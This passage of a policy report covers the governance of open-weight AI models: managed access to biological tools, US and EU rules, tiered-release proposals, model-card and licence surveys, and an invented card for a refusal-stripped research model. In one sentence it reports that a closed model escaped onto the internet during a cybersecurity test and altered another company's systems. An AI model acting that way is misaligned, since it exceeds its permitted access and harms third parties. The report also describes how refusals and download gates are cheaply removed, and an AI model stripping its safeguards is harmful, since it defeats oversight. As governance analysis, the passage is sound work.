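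Other researchers build models specifically for virology. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* introduces one, LucaVirus, and describes biosafety concerns as an obstacle to using general models in the field. One developer's decision to exclude viruses therefore does not determine what the public can download.

### Managed access for biological tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes common rules for developers. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. The framework sorts tools into four risk levels by how much their abilities could help someone misuse biology.

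Anyone could download a level 1 tool, including its code, training data and weights. For levels 2 to 4, users would have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter requirements for riskier tools. The requirements would be lighter for hosted access. For example, a virologist who wanted the weights of a level 3 tool would have to meet the level 3 criteria, but one who only needed to query a hosted copy could qualify under a lower level's criteria.

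Developers can also release only part of a model. Publishing the code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge a new method. A skilled team that also has the training data can recreate the model, but only if it can afford the computing.

Some biological models and databases already restrict access. Anyone can use AlphaFold 3 through Google DeepMind's servers, but only academic and other non-commercial users can get the weights. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms.

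The framework is not yet ready to settle difficult cases. Jaime Yassif says NTI's next steps are to define the risk tiers clearly and help develop a platform that demonstrates managed access. Evo 2 would be a good test case because it may belong at level 1 as released, but a worst-case test might put it higher.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a scheme modelled on banks' rules against money laundering. A host would verify each researcher's identity and institution, screen the sequences the model generates, and watch for activity that doesn't match the researcher's stated purpose. The continued monitoring would catch some people who pass the first check and misuse the model later.

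Governments and funders could also restrict the data. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on certain infectious disease data, similar to those for sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Such controls would make exclusions like Evo 2's harder to undo, because an attacker would lack the best material for retraining. They can do little about data that is already public, so they are most useful for data from new experiments that measure what makes a virus more dangerous.

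### Scientists' objections to restricting access

Scientists worry most that withholding data will hinder useful research. Limiting the information a model contains about viruses may also slow vaccine design, as Black and colleagues acknowledge, and speed matters most during an epidemic. This objection applies more strongly to leaving the data out than to managed access. If Evo 2's developers had trained a second version on human viruses and kept it on their servers, vaccine researchers could have applied to use it.

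O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar approach for closed language models. A provider could filter hazardous knowledge out of the model and let only trusted users connect it to a database containing that knowledge. The model's ability to use supplied information would then be an advantage.

Some research needs access to more than a model's outputs. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses Evo 2's internal calculations to look for antibiotic resistance in mixed samples of DNA. A host could make those calculations available, but a hospital may be unwilling or unable to send patients' DNA to an outside company. The tests that exposed the weaknesses of Evo 2's data exclusion also depended on access to its weights. Vetted researchers could have run them under restricted access, but the developers would then have had some control over who checked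 their work.

Vetting can also be unfair to scientists at small or poorly funded institutions. Carter and Butchello want the criteria to accommodate legitimate users in "diverse circumstances", and ask funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the rules. But a hosted service may close when its grant ends, leaving users without a model they could have kept running if they had downloaded it.

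Restricting a weak tool achieves little if another group could cheaply copy it. This objection is less persuasive for a model that took unusual amounts of computing or unpublished data to train. On present evidence, Evo 2 is weak enough on human viruses that an open download is reasonable. A similar model that could reliably predict which changes make a human virus more dangerous should stay on its developer's servers, with access for vetted virologists.

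## Government proposals to review or restrict open-weight releases

Evo 2's developers decided for themselves what to withhold. A government could instead require developers to submit a model for testing before publishing its weights, and forbid publication if the model failed. The US federal government has considered restricting open weights several times since 2024 but has so far not done so. The European Union regulates the developers of the largest open models, but not most of the people who modify those models.

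### The NTIA's choice to monitor

In July 2024 the NTIA (2024) recommended that the US government watch for risks from open-weight models without restricting those then available. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* compares this recommendation with two alternatives. The first is to restrict weights, for example by prohibiting their publication, controlling exports or licensing the firms that receive them. The second is to leave developers alone and perhaps subsidise open models.

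The agency accepted that restrictions might put some biological models out of attackers' reach, but restrictions could also hamper safety research and push investment abroad. A badly drawn rule would also miss known harms. For example, people make sexual images of children with models well below 10 billion weights, the minimum size for the agency's category of powerful "dual-use" models. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as some courts have held for source code. Legal scholars disagree, so a US ban would probably face a long court case.

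NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It proposed that the government choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and consider acting when a model crossed one. Possible actions included ordering model hubs to remove certain weights or limit who could access them.

The NTIA also introduced the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. Restrictions work best during this period, because an ability may be impossible to remove once an open model has it. The principle is sound, but the runway is short. If open models follow 6 to 12 months behind, a government that takes four months to test a closed model and nine to write a rule will finish too late. To act in time, it would need to agree on the thresholds and the response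 beforehand. The NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks, and it left the thresholds for others to set.

### The export rule that excluded published weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration published a rule controlling exports of advanced chips and of the weights of certain closed models. As *The Open Weight Paradox* points out, the rule excluded any model whose weights were public. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a leading closed model's weights to one customer abroad, but would not have needed one to publish the same weights for anyone to download.

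A company that sells access to a closed model has a strong commercial reason not to publish it, so this was less of a loophole than it sounds. Still, the rule protected American companies' secrets much better than it limited the spread of dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### The executive order of June 2026

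President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order requires officials to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials. The definition sets no minimum size or amount of training, and it doesn't cover biology, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

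The order also directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order gives officials no power to block a release, and it states that nothing in the part on the framework authorises compulsory licensing or clearance for publishing or distributing new models.

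The order doesn't mention open weights. An open-weight model could qualify, since the definition depends only on what a model can do. But the 30-day period suits a developer that releases a model in stages. A developer that uploads its weights straight to a hub has no trusted partners to release them to first.

The White House told leading US companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face testing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that American open-weight models were exempt too. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that an exempt model might face review later if its abilities increased sharply.

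The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so what the public knows about the exemption comes mostly from unnamed sources. When Conner (2026) wrote about the framework in *The Many Open Questions* in October, it was still unclear which models it covered.

The exemption covers the models for which an early review matters most. Nobody can correct the copies after release, so a later review would come too late.

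MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives an example of how arbitrary it is to test closed models but exempt open-weight ones. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version from testing just because anyone will be able to download it.

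Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended a flexible framework, saying that a regulatory regime would strangle growth and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted. His objection to writing detailed tests into law is reasonable, but the order already lets officials update the test, and they could use the same test on open-weight models.

### Developments in November and December 2026

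The administration has not changed its position. In late November a White House official told Reuters that the administration had a "clear and long-standing policy" of strong support for open-weight models (*Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, The Straits Times). Trump and his vice-president had just pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models, according to people familiar with the matter.

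The administration is more willing to act against Chinese models. It is considering whether to require US companies to disclose their use of them. Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives want to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, and to give American developers of open models more computing power. These measures could reduce dependence on China or the risk of espionage, but they would do little about misuse, because criminals could still use the models.

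In September, six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes as voluntary commitments on model controls and audits. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They could prevent accidents like Meta's, but they don't apply to copies that other people run. The announced milestones include nothing about hubs, although Nvidia now owns the largest one.

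Congress may go further after the Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to rework the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would expand reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help build new models. None of the reported changes singles out open weights. A group of business leaders has also called for the government to have the power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. The government would have to use that power before an open-weight model's weights were uploaded.

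### Banning models that fail a review

MacCarthy argues that a mandatory review is pointless unless the government can ban the models that fail it. Critics reply that nobody can ban files that spread around the world within minutes. He answers that most people get weights from a hub such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all American companies that a US ban could cover. A banned model would survive in obscure parts of the internet, but ordinary companies wouldn't want to look for it there.

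He is right about ordinary users, but he goes too far when he writes that bad actors "would have to" use such services. Copies of a model can survive on other sites or as torrents, and gpt-oss-120b needs only a single processor, which an attacker could own. A ban on cloud hosting would be more effective against models that need a rack of processors, though an attacker could still rent a rack in another country.

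Suppose 10,000 people would misuse a certain model, of whom 9,000 are casual users and 1,000 are skilled attackers. If a ban stops 80 percent of the casual users and 5 percent of the skilled attackers, it stops 7,250 people, almost three-quarters of the total. But if each skilled attacker does 20 times as much damage as a casual user, the ban prevents only about 28 percent of the damage, though that could still make it well worth having.

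MacCarthy compares his proposal with gun control, which also works imperfectly. The comparison is weak because seizing a gun takes it out of circulation, while a single surviving copy of a model can supply everyone. His comparison with child abuse images is better because people can copy those as easily as models, and laws against them have made them harder to find without eliminating them.

He also responds to the objection that testing open models is futile because users can strip out the safeguards. He writes that customers can remove a closed model's safeguards too, through fine-tuning. But the provider of a closed model can notice this and close the account. A better answer is that reviewers should test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

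### Foreign developers, existing copies and the cost to defenders

Many of the best open-weight models now come from China. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and even sceptics rated it about level with the best public models of early 2026, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). A US ban could force Hugging Face to remove the model, but Moonshot could keep offering it on its own site or on a Chinese hosting site. The journalist Tony Peng argues that banning such models would therefore stop only legitimate American users, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

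MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which threaten both countries. He would also require any model sold in the United States to comply with US safety rules. This would give Chinese developers some reason to comply, because many American businesses pay for or build on their models. It would put less pressure on a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money at home. The NTIA likewise concluded that restrictions would depend heavily on agreement with other countries.

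The timing of a ban matters as much as which developers it covers. If the government bans a model six months after release, law-abiding companies have to rebuild their products, while attackers keep their copies. A ban before release disrupts law-abiding users much less because nobody depends on the model yet. The government can do this only with developers it can reach, but the smaller disruption is the strongest reason to review American open-weight models before release, even if Chinese models are not reviewed.

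A ban could also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July 2026 attack on its servers. A review that tests for hacking ability would tend to fail the models most useful to people who repair software. The government could reduce this harm by allowing vetted security teams to keep using a banned model, though small teams would face the same obstacles they face in getting vetted access to closed models.

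Restrictions may also protect companies that sell closed models from cheaper rivals. Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, fears that a crackdown on open weights would harm small companies trying to compete with established ones. The extent of the harm depends on the threshold for restricting a model. Start-ups would still have plenty of models to use if a rule restricted only two or three a year, but a rule based on size could restrict dozens of harmless ones.

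### The July letter and Dario Amodei's reply

Huang and more than 70 companies defended open weights in their July 2026 letter. They urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible and transparent. They wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to detect and simulate attacks. They also claimed that openness lets people find and fix vulnerabilities.

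Anthropic did not sign, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply. He disagreed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that it was "at least as likely" that "the opposite will be true", according to CBS News. He warned that a sufficiently capable model could use publicly available material to help someone spread an infectious disease. He has called for mandatory government safety reviews of open and closed models.

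Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips for running open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But their positions would conflict only if a model failed review, because the letter opposes prohibition and Amodei wants reviews.

The letter is right that open weights help people find flaws in safeguards, as outside tests of Evo 2 did. But open weights also make those flaws harder to fix, because people who want to exploit them can keep the old version. Amodei's point about disease is more speculative, since the randomized trial with novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 chatbots. It is a good argument for testing new models but not yet for prohibiting existing ones.

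### The EU AI Act's rules on open models

The EU's AI Act already requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document how it made the model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model.

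A provider loses this exemption if its model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. The provider must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights does not affect whether a model falls into this category.

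Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who alters a model becomes a provider too if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A common estimate of training computing is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. If Larch, the invented model with 70 billion weights, had learned from 30 trillion tokens, its training would have taken about 1.26 × 10^25 operations, so the Act would presume systemic risk. A hobbyist who then trained away its refusals with 10 million tokens would use 4.2 × 10^18 operations, a millionth of the 4.2 × 10^24 threshold for becoming a provider.

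Almost everyone who makes uncensored derivatives therefore falls outside these rules. Many would probably be exempt anyway because they aren't acting commercially. The one-third rule is a poor way to decide who has made a model dangerous, because removing refusals takes so little computing, though it is a fair way to decide who has built a new model. The EU's ban on systems for sexual deepfakes depends on what a system is for or can easily do, so it is more likely to cover alterations that take little computing.

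Most of the responsibility falls on the original developer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice recognises that developers can't easily monitor open weights after release, and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users. Larch's developer can easily foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals, so a serious risk assessment should include a test without them.

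The Act also applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, such as a Chinese developer whose large model Europeans can download. But the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business in Europe.

### Two proposals for tiered release

Other proposals would tie how openly a model is released to how dangerous it is. In *Beyond the Binary* (written in July 2025, posted as a preprint in February 2026), Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. They object that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In 2025 Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it might help with biological or other weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks.

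Under this proposal, most models could stay open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could let credentialed researchers download it, much as medical databases vet people who request patient data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. Developers would withhold any model they could not release safely. Government AI safety institutes would help develop the thresholds and tests.

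*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes giving regulators more control. Tier 1 is for learning and includes models with open weights. Tier 2 is for research and development, with stricter checks on users as models become more capable. Tier 3 is for the most capable models, whose weights the public can't download.

An independent body would rate each model from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The model's tier is the highest of the four ratings: T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S). A model rated 1, 1, 1 and 3 belongs in Tier 3. Toh and Jain also write the permitted breadth of access as X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), where X runs from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous download). The limit B can't rise as capability, autonomy or stakes increase, and can't fall as demonstrated safety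 improves. They give no numbers for B, so the formula is a general principle that can't yet be used to decide how much access to allow for a particular model.

Suppose Larch's developer builds Larch 2, which can break into well-defended networks and work for hours without supervision. The developer offers it for security research, and tests show that anyone with the weights could cheaply remove its refusals. Toh and Jain's ratings for it might be 3 for capability, 3 for autonomy, 2 for stakes and 2 for purpose and safety, which would put it in Tier 3.

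| | Özcan and colleagues | Toh and Jain |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, using shared standards | An independent body |
| Vetted researchers | Could download the weights if this is safe enough | Hosted or similarly controlled access, with logs and the power to revoke it |
| Other users | A sandbox, or nothing | Nothing, unless they belong to a vetted organisation |
| If the safeguards later prove impossible to remove | A wider release, perhaps an open download | Easier access within Tier 3, but still no public download |

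The two proposals differ most over vetted downloads. Özcan and colleagues would let a university download Larch 2 and study its internal calculations on the university's own machines. Toh and Jain don't expressly forbid this, but nobody can revoke a file that a university already has. Toh and Jain's stricter approach seems better for a model as dangerous as Larch 2, because a single copy stolen from a laboratory could make the restrictions ineffective. The university could still do much of its research on the developer's servers.

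Özcan and colleagues' approach is better if safeguards improve. In Toh and Jain's scheme, a high capability rating keeps a model in Tier 3 however safe it proves, so developers have less reason to invest in protections that survive retraining. The highest-rating rule could also be too strict for specialised models. Evo 2 might get a high rating simply because it designs DNA, although published tests suggest it is weak on human viruses.

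Neither proposal deals well with foreign competitors. Toh and Jain admit that weights will leak and that some developers will publish theirs regardless of the rules, so they expect tiers only to make such releases rarer and more expensive. If a foreign company published a model as capable as Larch 2, keeping Larch 2 in a restricted tier would prevent little further misuse but would still inconvenience researchers. A regulator would then have to decide whether to relax the restrictions, and neither proposal includes guidance on that decision.

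## What 500 model cards say about safety, permitted use and licences

While governments debate such rules, developers of open-weight models set most conditions themselves, in documents they publish with the weights. A model card describes a model, how its developer made and tested it, and its intended uses. An acceptable use policy lists the uses the developer forbids. A licence permits people to use, change and share the model, sometimes on conditions.

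*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the model cards for the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| What the model came with | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
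| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The last figure depends heavily on how Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2 percent of the sample, are counted. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Counting it would have raised the share to 40.4 percent. They were right to leave it out, since someone could read everything on a Qwen model's page without learning that the policy exists.

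The amount of safety language in a card depended mainly on who wrote it. Cards from Meta and Google contained many more safety-related words than Qwen's. The number of downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation, but every model in the sample was very popular, so popularity may still make a difference across the whole hub.

### How the researchers searched the cards

Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words related to 12 categories of risk from a 2024 guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found words about information security in 288 cards, words about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256, and words about bias in 183. About half of the most popular open-weight models therefore appear to come with some statement about weapons of mass destruction.

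The keyword counts almost certainly overstate how many cards discuss weapons or information security. The word list for weapons includes every word beginning with "capabilit", and the list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability". The phrase "tool-use capabilities" in the card for Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, a language model released after the survey, would be enough to count the card in both categories. The 75.2 percent figure apparently comes from the same search, so it probably overstates how many cards have a real safety section.

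The search could also miss the clearest warnings. None of the lists includes "uncensored", "abliterated" or any form of "refuse", so a card whose only warning was "abliterated, no refusals" would score zero. The search would also give a point to a card that described the model as not dangerous.

Chae and colleagues' criticism of what the cards contain is more convincing. Safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what the developer tested or when the safeguards fail. Many cards also omit which other models influenced the new one. For example, a developer may have trained the new model on another model's answers, and it may have learned to refuse similar requests. Chae and colleagues don't report how many cards have either fault.

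The sample is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in hazardous models. It covers only the most popular models, which come mostly from well-known companies. GPT-4chan, whose card warned plainly about racist output, had about 1,400 downloads before the block, far too few to qualify. The survey is therefore good evidence of what ordinary users encounter but provides little information about how people document deliberately unsafe models. A random sample of uncensored models would be more informative, and one person could read 100 of their cards in about 17 hours, at ten minutes each.

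### What each document can do

The information in a model card can prevent accidents and help a hub decide whether to restrict the model, but the card doesn't oblige the reader to do anything.

A use policy describes the uses a developer objects to. Honest companies will often follow it without the threat of legal action, and a hub can cite it when removing a model. Whether it is legally binding depends on how the developer presents it.

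A licence has more legal force because copying a protected work without permission is unlawful. According to Chae and colleagues, courts treat an open-source licence as permission the owner offers to everyone, so it takes effect without the user agreeing to anything. Someone who breaks its conditions loses the permission.

A separate use policy takes rights away from the user, so it normally needs the user's agreement. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Chae and colleagues cite a 2014 case in which an appeals court refused to hold a customer of the bookseller Barnes & Noble to such terms. Alibaba would have an even weaker case against someone who downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face, because the model's page there doesn't link to the policy.

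### Apache 2.0 beside a list of forbidden uses

The most common licence was Apache 2.0, which covered 223 of the 500 models. Together with MIT and other permissive licences, it accounted for 61.4 percent of the sample. Apache 2.0 gives everyone perpetual and irrevocable permission to copy, change and distribute the work. People who redistribute it must pass on the licence, mark the files they have changed and keep certain notices. The licence does not restrict what people use the work for.

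Suppose that a company releases a model under Apache 2.0 and publishes a separate policy that forbids military use. A weapons manufacturer downloads the model and builds it into a targeting system. When the company objects, the manufacturer replies that the licence permits this and that it never agreed to anything else. Chae and colleagues think the licence would often override the policy, and on these facts the manufacturer seems to have the better argument. (They also cite section 9 of the licence as showing that users needn't accept it, but in the text they reprint, that section is about warranties. Their main argument doesn't depend on it.)

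The manufacturer's position would be weaker if it had clicked to accept both documents, because a person can receive a broad permission and separately promise not to use all of it. A court might still ask which document was meant to prevail, and the developer would be responsible for the confusion because it wrote both.

Developers often can't avoid this problem by adding the forbidden uses to the licence, because then they could no longer call it open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely accepted definition of the term, does not approve licences that exclude particular fields of use.

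For gpt-oss, OpenAI largely avoided the conflict by asking users only to comply with the law. A participant in *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, praised this policy as simple but wondered whether such clauses are needed, since people must obey the law anyway. The policy therefore creates little legal confusion but adds almost no protection beyond the law itself.

### Licences that include the forbidden uses

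Of the 500 models, 89 had a customised licence that contained a use policy. Another 17, all versions of Google's Gemma, had cards that mentioned a separate use policy.

Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, are the best-known attempt to create a standard licence of this type. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion both use one. Stable Diffusion's licence restricts discriminatory uses, exploitative uses, and some medical and legal uses, among others. In 2023 Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* listed promoting RAILs among the company's safety measures.

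Meta's licence for Llama 4 works similarly. The use policy is part of the licence, and Meta can terminate the licence of someone who violates it. This is much clearer than Apache 2.0 with a separate policy, because one document both gives permission and limits it.

Licences that forbid certain uses can be hard to combine. Someone who merges two models may have to follow two different lists of forbidden uses. The GNU General Public License, an open-source licence common in software, forbids people from adding restrictions when they pass on a work, so it conflicts with a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which restricts use. Chae and colleagues report that DeepSeek offers its distilled models, smaller models trained on a larger model's answers, under the MIT licence, but that the terms of the models they were built from also apply. A user who checks only for the MIT licence could miss those terms.

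Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence for models. It would add Meta's Llama 4 policy as an exhibit and let the developer terminate the licence of anyone who seriously violates it. Anyone who used the model to create another would have to start the new model's name with the original model's name, which would help moderators find derivatives.

The draft would require anyone who distributes an altered model to state in its card that they changed it, and to keep the attribution notices from the original card. An important gap is that they would not have to keep the safety warnings. The hobbyist who turned the invented model Larch into Larch Free could delete every warning from Larch's card and still comply. An added clause could fix this by requiring people to keep each warning or explain why it no longer applies.

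Under the revised licence, some developers could also lose the EU AI Act's exemption for open models, because a licence that forbids certain uses may not qualify. A developer that adds restrictions for safety could therefore face more paperwork than one that adds none.

### Copyright in weights and the need for assent

All of these licences assume that the developer has a right to license the weights, but copyright may not protect them. Courts have long protected software code. Copyright requires a human author, however, and an automatic training process sets the weights' values. Chae and colleagues write that no court has settled the question and that weights are less likely than code to qualify.

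If copyright doesn't protect weights, users don't need the developer's permission to copy them, so terminating a licence doesn't remove any permission they need. The developer would then have to rely mainly on contract, which binds only people who have agreed to it.

For example, a researcher accepts a model's terms, downloads it and gives a copy to a friend, who uses it for fraud. If the weights are protected, the friend may copy them only under the licence, so the developer may have a claim against both people. If the weights aren't protected, the developer may be able to sue the researcher for breaking a promise, but not the friend, who made no promise. The friend's fraud is a crime whatever the licence says.

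Courts may decide that model weights have no copyright, so the revised Apache licence licenses the developer's "intellectual property or other rights" instead of only its copyright. That wording covers any right the developer has, but it can't create one. The draft also doesn't include a step at which the user accepts it. Chae and colleagues separately suggest asking users to consent and acknowledge safety information when they download a model. This may matter more than the new wording, since a recorded agreement could still bind the user even if weights have no copyright.

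### How Apertus 1.5 records agreement

Apertus 1.5 already uses such a step. The Swiss AI Initiative, led by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre (CSCS), released the model on 24 July 2026 in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. CSCS (2026) says the licence is Apache 2.0, which allows research and commercial use.

The Apertus v1.5 files are behind a gated download. Users who click "Agree" confirm that they have read and accept both Apache 2.0 and an acceptable use policy, and they share their username and email address with the developers. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gate records users' assent and lets the developers contact people who deploy the model about updates. The report does not claim that the gate is legally sufficient.

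The gate gives the developers stronger evidence of agreement than Alibaba has with Qwen, because they can show that a particular account clicked to accept the policy, not just that a footer linked to it. They can also use the email addresses to tell users about a serious fault. Swiss AI advises users to download new weights every six months, partly because the developers update their filters after people ask them to delete personal data.

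Users accept the policy and the Apache 2.0 licence with a single click, and the gate has no rule for which prevails if they conflict. The developers could add a sentence giving the policy priority, but the combined terms would then be less permissive than Apache 2.0.

People can also get the model without clicking to accept the policy. A participant in *Apertus* argued that someone who downloaded the previous version could pass it on under Apache 2.0, and that recipients would need to comply only with that licence. The policy might still bind the person who passed it on. This reading fits the text of Apache 2.0, which does not require people to pass on a separate policy.

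Other people use Apertus on someone else's servers. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) offers a chat with the smaller model, "no login necessary". The chat's users never see the download gate, so Apertus's developers have no record that they agreed to anything. This isn't necessarily less safe, because Public AI can set its own rules and filter requests.

### Warnings in machine-readable fields

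A Hugging Face card begins with a short header that software can read. Several of its fields can carry a warning or a condition:

| Field | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Links a derivative to the model it came from | The uploader can leave it out |
| Licence | Shows a short label such as "apache-2.0" | The label doesn't include separate use policies |
| Gate text | Holds the conditions that users see before download | Copying the text doesn't turn on the gate |
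| "Not For All Audiences" tag | Makes visitors click through a warning | Users can turn the warning off in their settings |

Hugging Face introduced the tag to help people avoid violent and sexual content they hadn't asked for. It is a poor label for a model that can help break into networks, and the pop-up doesn't specify the danger. Other users can propose adding the tag to someone else's model, but Hugging Face told them in 2023 to wait for the author to accept the change. An author who wants to hide a danger can ignore the proposal unless Hugging Face staff step in.

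Whoever uploads a derivative writes a new header for it, and can copy the original model's fields, change them or leave them blank. Three derivatives of Apertus show how much the header's contents depend on the uploader.

The most careful modified version is a text-only Apertus 1.5. In *apertus v1.5 8b text*, the uploader, andreasmartin, links to the original, includes its licence and use policy, and lists every change, as Apache 2.0 requires. The uploader also rebuilt the gate, which Apache 2.0 doesn't require. Approval is automatic, but users still have to accept the policy. The original developers don't receive these users' details through the new gate, so they can't warn them of a fault.

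jondale, in *Apertus 8B Instruct 2509 GGUF*, published a compressed copy of the earlier Apertus 1.0. The page links to the base model and gives Swiss AI full credit, but it has no gate and doesn't mention the use policy. This was probably not an attempt to evade anything. The uploader was converting a file format and had no particular reason to think about the policy.

The third uploader removed the gate on purpose. *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated* offers the same model "without privacy-violating gating mechanism" and reproduces the policy on its page. Readers can learn what the developers forbid, but nobody records whether they agree to it. The privacy complaint deserves some sympathy, because a person may not want to give an email address to use a free model. Still, a gate can do little once a single user who objects to it uploads an ungated copy.

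Chae and colleagues suggest that hubs could automatically pass safety information from a model to its derivatives, and that developers could sign their model cards cryptographically so that readers can detect changes. As a simpler first step, when an uploader names a base model that has a gate or a warning, Hugging Face could copy it to the new page and ask for a reason if the uploader removes it. Uploaders could avoid this by leaving the base model blank, but automatic copying would prevent most accidental losses.

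### A template for safety cards

Chae and colleagues also offer a template for a separate safety card. In it, developers name the base model, any models whose answers they trained on, and any AI system that graded the new model during training. They then describe how they taught the model to refuse, who tried to break its safeguards, and how it responds to harmful requests, including direct requests, rephrased ones, fictional scenarios and conversations that escalate gradually. A sample answer is "Refuses 95% of direct requests".

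Later parts of the template cover known faults, untested areas and derivatives. The template includes a warning that its safety results apply only to the exact version tested, and an instruction to test the model again after altering it. It also includes a question about whether the card, use policy and licence agree, which would have exposed the problem with Qwen.

The template is a clear improvement on "may generate harmful content". Its questions about origin are particularly useful for hubs, because a model descended from a highly capable one deserves more attention. But the template suits ordinary chatbots better than hazardous models. Its example subjects are medical, legal and financial advice, self-harm and child safety, and it has no line for how much the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Most of its questions about behaviour measure how well a model refuses.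 An uncensored model will obviously refuse little, and moderators need to know what it can do.

The template also makes numerical results optional, on the principle that a model's origin matters more than its scores. That is reasonable for a small developer with an ordinary model, but a developer who has deliberately removed a capable model's safeguards should have to publish at least one measurement of what the modified model can do.

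The template's length is another problem. It has dozens of boxes, and a volunteer who uploads a compressed copy of a model will leave most of them empty. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that compulsory disclosures often fail to inform people, but argue that developers are more sophisticated readers than consumers. This is true of companies but much less true of hobbyists. They also accept that developers may report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by hubs. A short card with a few compulsory lines would probably work better for people who upload derivatives.

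### A card for an invented unsafe model

Suppose Larch's developer released it under Apache 2.0. To test whether hosts' filters can detect requests for attack code, a university laboratory then trains away the model's refusals. It wants to share the altered model, Larch-NoRefusal, with other researchers. Apache 2.0 lets people set their own terms for versions they have modified, so the laboratory writes a research agreement and approves each applicant by hand before they can download the files. A short model card could read as follows.

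| Line | Text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Larch-NoRefusal 70B, a deliberately unsafe research model | Information |
| Origin | Made from Larch 70B, version 1.0, released under Apache 2.0 | Information |
| What we changed | We trained the model to stop refusing. We added no material about cyberattacks. We are not publishing the training data. | Information |
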